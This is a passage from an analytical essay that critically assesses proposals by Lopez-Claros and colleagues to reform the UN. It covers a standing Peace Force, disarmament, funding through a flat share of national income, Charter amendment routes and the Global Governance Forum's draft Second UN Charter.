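Citizens of any one country could make up at most 5 percent of either part of the Force. The same limit would apply to each part's land, sea and air branches and to the officers of each branch. No unit of more than 100 people could be made up entirely of citizens of one country. The Assembly would divide the world into 11 to 20 regions, each with between 5 and 10 percent of the Standing Force and of its weapons. The Force would have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its first equipment would come from national armies as they disarmed,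 and later equipment would come from the UN's own factories.

The Executive Council would appoint officials to the Military Staff Committee, which would command the Force under the Council's instructions. Except in self-defence, the Force could act only with authorisation from the Assembly, or from the Council if the Assembly had given it that power. It would have to use the least force necessary, give a warning where possible, and return to its bases afterwards.

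Under Article 42 of the present Charter, the Security Council "may take" military action if it considers sanctions inadequate. Under the revised article, the Assembly, or the Council with its authority, "shall direct" such action by the Peace Force. Clark and Sohn reasoned that the UN would otherwise have to admit it was powerless. However, the duty to act begins only once the Assembly or Council has judged sanctions inadequate, and reluctant governments could avoid it by never making that judgment. During the killing in Rwanda, some governments denied that it was genocide.

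The UN can currently use force only to maintain or restore international peace. The revised article would also let it use force to enforce the Charter and any law the Assembly passes under it. A state could therefore face military action for keeping a forbidden weapons plant, even if it had threatened nobody.

### Disarmament

The Force would be strong only if national armies became much weaker. Its upper limit of 1,200,000 was about 6 percent of the world's active soldiers in 2018. A force of 800,000 would have been about 4 percent, and less than half the size of China's armed forces. Lopez-Claros and colleagues therefore propose building it while countries disarm, until each keeps only the forces it needs for internal order.

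A government with a dangerous neighbour would want to see the Force working before it gave up its own army, but the Force could not protect it against a large power until that power had disarmed too. During the transition, each member would put a tenth of its forces at the UN's disposal, about 2 million soldiers in total on the 2018 figures, with a quarter of them ready for immediate action. The arrangement closely resembles the unfulfilled Article 43 of the UN Charter. The obligation would be more precise, but the UN would again depend on national governments to keep their word at the most dangerous stage.

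### The cost

Lopez-Claros and colleagues estimate that a force of 800,000 would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 for each person on Earth, compared with $234 per person for the world's current military spending. With a population of about 7.6 billion, the $21 figure should be closer to $20.

The estimate is $187,500 per soldier, about a third of it for pay and benefits. That is roughly twice what the world's armed forces now spend per active soldier, but much less than the United States spends. The US defence budget in 2018 was about $2,050 per resident, according to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, or around $500,000 for each of its 1.3 million active troops. At that rate the Force would cost about $400 billion. The American figure includes nuclear weapons, which the Force would not have, but the Force would also need ships, aircraft and bases across the world. The estimate covers 800,000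 soldiers, so the Reserve and a larger Standing Force would cost more.

The comparison between $21 and $234 also assumes that disarmament succeeds. In a note to the chapter, Lopez-Claros and colleagues explain that they are comparing the Force with all military spending, and accept that someone still has to work out which services it would replace. If countries kept their armies, the $21 would be added to the $234, and the world would pay about $255 per person. Even after full disarmament, countries would pay for the forces that keep internal order. Nearly all the saving comes from disarmament, so the Force is worth its cost mainly if it makes disarmament possible. The Force would also cost nearly twice the $79.8 billion that the book's proposed contributions would raise.

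### What Rwanda shows

Lopez-Claros and colleagues base their case for the Force mostly on the failures of troops borrowed from national governments. In May 1994, the Security Council decided to enlarge its mission in Rwanda, which it had earlier shrunk. Nineteen governments had promised to keep troops on standby for the UN, but none agreed to send any. After the genocide, the secretary-general asked 60 governments for soldiers to protect 1.2 million Rwandan refugees in Zaire, and again got none. At Srebrenica in 1995, an outnumbered Dutch battalion stood by while Serbian forces rounded up some 8,000 Muslim men and boys, whom they then killed. Peacekeepers answer to their own governments as well as to the UN, and a government that fears casualties will often tell its troops to hold back.

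This is strong evidence for having some soldiers who answer only to the UN, but much weaker evidence for having 800,000. Lopez-Claros and colleagues report a consensus among experts that a modest force could have prevented much of the killing in Rwanda. They need the larger force to deter states from attacking one another and to persuade them to disarm. Yet only two of the 49 conflicts active in 2016 were between states.

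Ordinary peacekeeping also has a better record than its famous failures suggest. Barbara Walter, Lise Howard and Page Fortna, in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (2019), report that dozens of researchers using different data and methods have found that peacekeeping substantially reduces violence. Successful missions include those in Namibia, Mozambique and Sierra Leone. Lopez-Claros and colleagues acknowledge this work in a footnote, but it deserves more weight in their argument. The UN spends only $8 to 9 billion a year on peacekeeping, so a modest increase might prevent many deaths for a small part of the Force's cost. But the research does not show that peacekeepers could stop an invasion, and the UN still depends on governments to lend it peacekeepers.

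### Misuse and nuclear weapons

A force able to defeat any national army could also do great harm. To prevent this, Lopez-Claros and colleagues rely on limits on nationality, the dispersal of bases and weapons, and the need for authorisation. They would also add a body of independent experts to monitor operations, especially interventions against genocide and other mass atrocities.

These rules would make it difficult for one country to take over the Force from within. They give less protection against a group of allies, since 20 countries with 5 percent of the posts each could fill the whole Force. They also do little to stop a majority from voting to use the Force unfairly. Lopez-Claros and colleagues admit that peace enforcement has so far fallen mainly on poorer countries, and they want such operations to become more technical than political. But the decision to invade a country is highly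 political, and under weighted voting the large economies would have more say in it than they now have in the Assembly.

The safeguards are also weakest in an extreme emergency. If the Assembly declared one, the Force could grow beyond 3,600,000 members, the nationality limits would lapse, and private arms factories could supply it. The Assembly could direct governments to help find recruits, and the rule against compulsory enlistment has an exception for such cases. Clark and Sohn needed some provision like this in case a large state rearmed, but it would let a majority remove several of the limits on its own power by declaring an emergency.

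Nuclear weapons are a harder problem because a force without them could not safely coerce a state that has them. The plan's only solution is to disarm that state first. If one government hid a few warheads during disarmament, it would be stronger than before, because nobody else could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Force is supposed to be able to find and destroy hidden warheads, but that would mean attacking a country that might use them. In 1992 Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then UN secretary-general, doubted that forces on call to the UN could ever handle even a major conventional army.

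Lopez-Claros and colleagues think military power achieves less than it used to, and point to the American defeat in Vietnam and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan. This supports their case that governments should want to disarm, but it also counts against the Force, which would face the same difficulties if it had to impose the Assembly's laws on a hostile population. They hope the Force would deter violence and so rarely have to fight, and compare it to a fund that Poland arranged in the early 1990s to defend its currency and never had to spend. But speculators believed Poland would use the money, and the Force would similarly deter a government planning an attack only if that government believed two-thirds of the votes would go against it.

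### A smaller alternative

*Revitalising UN Collective Security* (Johnstone, 2024) also starts from the failure of Article 43, but proposes a standing service of only 2,400 personnel to protect civilians. They would deploy quickly in small teams, with a mix of skills suited to each conflict. An older proposal, for an emergency service of 13,500, falls between this and the Peace Force in size. Johnstone hopes that a small service would make governments more willing to consider larger reforms, including the Article 43 troop agreements.

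A service of 2,400 people could not stop an army. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when the genocide began, and they could not halt it with the weapons and orders they had. But members of the service would already be trained and would need no government's permission to leave, so they could reach a threatened town while the Security Council was still asking for troops. Governments may not accept even a service this small. In 1948 Trygve Lie, the first secretary-general, proposed a UN guard of 5,000 to supervise truces and votes. The Soviet Union opposed it, the United States found it too ambitious, and Lie had to cut it to 800.

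## How it would be paid for and adopted

### A fixed share of national income

In *A New United Nations Funding Mechanism*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) propose that every member pay the UN the same share of its gross national income (GNI), the total yearly income of its residents, as a legal obligation of membership. Following Schwartzberg, they suggest a rate of about 0.1 percent. World GNI was $79.8 trillion in 2017, so this rate would have raised $79.8 billion. The whole UN system took in $49.3 billion in 2016, about $14 billion of it from assessed contributions.

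The General Assembly now bases each state's assessment on its income, then applies discounts for poor and indebted countries, a floor of 0.001 percent of the budget and a ceiling of 22 percent. Only the United States reaches the ceiling. Its share was 39.89 percent in the early years, until it pressed for a limit. Peacekeeping has a separate scale with further discounts. A flat rate would end the bargaining over these adjustments. Lopez-Claros and colleagues also expect it to quieten American complaints about paying 22 percent, since every country would pay at the same rate. That seems optimistic, because the American share would rise to about a quarter.

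Some of the $79.8 billion would replace voluntary funding. In 2016 donors gave $26.7 billion for purposes they chose, nearly twice total assessed contributions, and the General Assembly had little say over how the UN spent it. Lopez-Claros and colleagues think donors turned to this kind of funding because small states could outvote them on the regular budget. If votes in the Assembly roughly matched payments, donors might let the Assembly control the money again.

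A rate of 0.1 percent would not pay for the whole plan, since the International Peace Force alone would need about 0.19 percent. Together, the Force and the UN system's existing work, apart from peacekeeping, would cost about $190 billion a year, or 0.24 percent. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would allow members to raise the rate, for instance to retrain people who lose military jobs through disarmament. They also say 0.1 percent would leave a surplus, which the UN could keep for emergencies or invest, as Norway does with its oil revenue. This surplus would disappear once the UN began to build the Force.

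### What poor countries would pay

The main objection to a flat rate is that it isn't progressive. In 2015, assessed contributions were $9.88 per American, 8 cents per Indian, and a cent or less per person in Somalia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. At 0.1 percent of income, an American would pay about $60 and an Indian about $2. Average income in the ten poorest countries, which include Somalia and Congo, was about $418, so people there would pay about 42 cents. Americans would pay about 6 times as much as now, Indians about 25 times, and Congolese perhaps 40 times.

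Lopez-Claros and colleagues reply that the UN can spend most of its money in poorer countries, which would more than make up for the flat rate. They also point out that 0.1 percent of GNI is small compared with the 2 percent that countries typically spend on their armed forces. They think today's tiny payments have left many governments feeling that the UN is not really theirs.

The amounts are small, but the reply about spending is weaker than it looks. The rate would be a legal obligation, while the spending would depend on each year's budget, over which the large economies would have more say than they do now. If most of the money went to the Peace Force, it would also be harder to argue that poor countries were getting back more than they paid.

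### The alternatives

Lopez-Claros and colleagues consider three other ways to fund the UN, and think any of them would be better than the present arrangements.

Clark and Sohn would have subtracted an allowance for each inhabitant before working out a country's share:

Adjusted national product = national product − (population × allowance)

The allowance would be between 50 and 90 percent of average income in the ten poorest countries. Each country would pay in proportion to its adjusted product. Lopez-Claros and colleagues calculate that Malawi's share of the budget would fall from 0.002 percent in 2016–2018 to about 0.00005 percent. China's would rise from 7.9 to 14.8 percent and India's from 0.7 to 2.6, while Japan's would fall from 9.7 to 6.7. No country would have to pay more than 2.5 percent of its national product, a limit 25 times the book's proposed rate.

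Lopez-Claros and colleagues reject the allowance because extreme poverty has fallen since the 1950s and they want poor countries to have a stake in the UN. But the ten poorest countries would pay only about $100 million in total under the flat rate, so exempting them would cost the other members almost nothing. The allowance would resolve much of the fairness objection and add only one step to the calculation.

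The European Union's budget draws on a share of each member's GNI, customs duties that members collect on its behalf, and a share of value-added tax. The 2018 essay followed this model more closely than the book does, by tying payments to indirect taxes. The advantage is that the money arrives automatically, so governments cannot withhold it when they dislike a policy. But some countries have no value-added tax, and the UN would have to find an equivalent for them, such as a share of taxes on company profits.

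The last alternative is a tax on currency trading, which the economist James Tobin proposed in 1972 to discourage speculation. Supporters estimate that a tax of 0.05 percent on the more than $5 trillion traded each day in 2016 would raise about $600 billion a year. Tobin expected less revenue because the tax would reduce trading. Traders could also move to untaxed markets, as many did when Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s. Lopez-Claros and colleagues think such a tax could supplement the GNI contributions once the UN has shown that it can manage money well. They prefer the flat rate for now because it is simple and needs no new tax.

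### Whether members would pay

The UN's most urgent financial problem is that members do not pay what they owe. In January 2026 António Guterres, the secretary-general, warned governments that the organisation faced "imminent financial collapse". Unpaid contributions to the regular budget had reached a record of about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and the United States owed most of them.

A new formula would do little to stop states from withholding their dues. Assessed contributions are already a legal obligation, and under Article 19 of the Charter a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The Soviet Union fell that far behind in the 1960s because it objected to peacekeeping in the Congo. It threatened to leave the UN, and the other members compromised. The United States has used arrears to win staff cuts, a budget freeze, and promises that the UN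 would not create a standing army or even discuss international taxes. The book proposes a standing army and recommends that experts study international taxes.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues want governments to recommit to paying, and they expect weighted voting to make the large contributors more willing. It might, since those countries could win more votes on the budget. But they would also have much more money to withhold. At 0.1 percent, the United States would owe about $20 billion a year, compared with roughly $3 billion at 22 percent of 2016 assessed contributions. A reserve would help the UN survive a year or two without American money, but only if members had first paid enough to build it. Automatic payments on the European model would deal with the problem more directly, if national parliaments agreed to give up control of the money.

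### The permanent members' consent

The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose most from the proposed change to the Charter, and it cannot take effect without their consent. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment and two-thirds of UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members. Article 109 allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. But the conference's proposals need the same ratifications as an amendment under Article 108.

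In 1945 many governments accepted the veto only reluctantly. The compromise was Article 109(3) of the Charter, under which a review conference was expected within about ten years. The Assembly and the Council considered the conference in 1955, but it was never held.

In *Some Immediate Steps Forward*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) hope that enough governments will call a conference and that the permanent members will then feel obliged to go along. They note that governments have amended the Charter three times, and that in two cases some permanent members agreed only after the Assembly had proposed the change. These are fairly weak precedents, because none of the amendments took the veto from any permanent member. They enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15, enlarged the Economic and Social Council twice, and adjusted the vote needed to call a review conference.

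Lopez-Claros and colleagues suggested 2025, the UN's 80th anniversary, as a realistic date for a world conference on global institutions that would include governments, civil society and business, but no such conference took place that year.

### Founding a new organisation

In his 2017 Belgrade paper, Dahl described how reform could bypass the permanent members. If a few states held out, the rest could write a new charter, found a new organisation and transfer the UN's assets and agencies to it, much as the UN replaced the League of Nations. The states that held out would be left with "an empty structure" until they decided to join.

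Lopez-Claros and colleagues treat replacing the UN as a last resort. They cite a declaration from the 1945 San Francisco conference, which accepted that a state might withdraw from the UN if an amendment won the necessary majority but was not ratified. They suggest that a better-funded successor could then propose a merger with the old UN or a "buy-out" of it. This prospect might persuade the permanent members to accept reform.

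The permanent members have a little under half of the world's income, so 0.1 percent of every other country's income would raise about $40 billion a year, nearly three times the assessed contributions of 2016. The new organisation could pay for courts, a parliament and most of the UN's present work, so money would not be the main difficulty.

But it could not achieve the plan's main aims. The United States and China produce more than 40 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the five permanent members have nearly all of its nuclear weapons. Without them, the new Assembly's laws on climate and disarmament would bind only the countries that had agreed to join, and governments can already make such commitments by treaty. The comparison with the League is also misleading, because the League had already failed by 1945 and the great powers that had just won the war led the founding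 of the UN.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues point to treaties that governments concluded without the great powers' initial consent, including the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. These treaties show that middle-sized states and campaigners can write new law together, but the great powers may never accept it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. A new organisation without the great powers might still be worth having for its members, but it would not reduce the largest dangers.

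### The Second UN Charter

The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) is the closest to a revised version of the plan. Lopez-Claros directed the project and Dahl helped to draft the text. The reviewers included former foreign ministers of Sweden and Brazil and a former president of Slovenia, but governments did not negotiate it. The draft makes large concessions so that states might accept it.

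| Subject | The 2020 book | The Second UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Weighted votes | One vote for each state |
| Second chamber | Advisory at first | Shares power over the budget, vetoes and emergency law |
| Security Council | Replaced by a 24-seat Executive Council without vetoes | Enlarged to 25 members, keeping the five permanent members and their veto |
| Overriding a veto | Not needed | Two-thirds of both assemblies |
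| Binding law | Peace and security, with the environment to follow | Threats to human survival only, by four-fifths of both assemblies |
| International Court of Justice | Compulsory jurisdiction | Compulsory jurisdiction, and review of UN decisions |
| Human rights | A tribunal with binding rulings | A stronger Human Rights Council |
| Peace Force | A standing force and a reserve, with limits on their size | The same two parts, with numbers left to a later protocol |
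| Funding | About 0.1 percent of GNI | Contributions set by the Assembly, and other sources under a later protocol |

The new second chamber, the Parliamentary Assembly, would gain the most. Small states would have more seats than their populations warrant, and no state could have more than a tenth of the seats. National parliaments or voters would choose the members. Unequal representation is better suited to this chamber than to the General Assembly, because small states would keep their equal General Assembly votes and have less reason to oppose the reform.

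Weighted voting remains mainly to protect the largest contributors. A budget would need two-thirds of the General Assembly, including a majority of the ten largest contributors, and a majority of the Parliamentary Assembly. Any five of the ten largest contributors could therefore block a budget, since the other five would not be a majority. The Global Governance Forum also offers an alternative Security Council closer to the book's Executive Council. Every state would belong to it through one of 25 seats. Votes would be based on population, and China, India and the United States would each have 10 percent.

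The new lawmaking power is very narrow. Both assemblies would have to determine that there was an urgent threat to the survival of humanity "in whole or in part". Their resolutions could not single out one country or deal with acts of aggression, and the International Court of Justice could strike them down. If all 193 states voted in the General Assembly, 39 could block a resolution, however small their populations. A law to cut the use of fossil fuels would probably fail, because many more than 39 countries produce or depend on them. A new Earth System Council of 54 states would coordinate environmental policy but could not bind anyone. The drafters suggest letting it set binding limits on greenhouse gases, but only as an option for discussion.

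They keep much of the book's text on the Peace Force, including the 5 percent limit on any one nationality, but concede that such a force is unlikely to be politically feasible at present. The Security Council would direct it, so a permanent member could still veto its use unless both assemblies overrode the veto. The veto would not apply to enforcing judgments of the International Court of Justice, and a Council member that was a party to the case would have to abstain.

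The drafters have also worked out in more detail how a new Charter could replace the current one. A conference held outside Article 109 would recommend the new Charter by a two-thirds vote. It would take effect once a majority of UN members, currently 97, had ratified it, and the old Charter would end six months later. All existing members would automatically belong to the new UN, even if they had not ratified the new Charter. The model is the United States Constitution, which took effect after nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, although the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen to agree to any change.

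Automatic membership is the weakest part of the plan. A treaty does not normally bind a state that has not accepted it, and 97 states could not end the 1945 Charter for the other 96. The drafters admit that states that had not accepted the new Charter could deny having any legal obligations under it. They expect this to matter less in practice, because a government that used the new organisation would find it awkward to ignore decisions it disliked. That may be true of small states, but the United States and Russia have often used the present UN while ignoring decisions they disliked. They could also claim that the old Security Council still existed, with their vetoes intact.

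### Less ambitious routes

Reform within the present Charter has achieved more than Lopez-Claros and colleagues allow when they dismiss it as tinkering. Peacekeeping began without an amendment. The General Assembly created the Human Rights Council in 2006, and in 2015 it opened up the selection of the secretary-general, which produced about a dozen public candidates the following year. Even in endorsing their book, Robert Rotberg of the Harvard Kennedy School wrote that "Change comes slowly, but this book is a prodding catalyst." Lopez-Claros and colleagues themselves propose an advisory parliament that would need no amendment. They also suggest starting with a binding limit on greenhouse gases, as European integration started with coal and steel. Governments could take any of these steps without first accepting the whole plan, and if one failed, the others could still go ahead. However,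 a binding climate limit would still need the consent of the largest emitters, and the Assembly cannot remove the veto by resolution.

Others would concentrate on the veto. It protects the permanent members from action against them and lets them block amendments that might end this protection. Cord Meyer, an American war veteran who attended the San Francisco conference, complained soon afterwards that a major power could break every principle in the Charter and remain a member. A single amendment on the veto would be easier to explain than a new system of votes, courts and taxes, and small states would keep their equal votes. But the permanent members would have to ratify it, and they have a serious argument for refusing. The veto keeps the UN from going to war with a nuclear power and gives the great powers a reason to stay.

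A deeper doubt applies to any world legislature, however well designed. Immanuel Kant, who wanted a federation of free states, feared in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single world government would end in despotism. People can sometimes leave a badly governed country, and they can see from other countries that a different policy works better. Under a world Assembly, nobody could leave, and a bad law would apply everywhere at once. Lopez-Claros and colleagues answer with limited powers and judicial review. These would protect well against ordinary mistakes, but they would depend on judges elected by the same Assembly.
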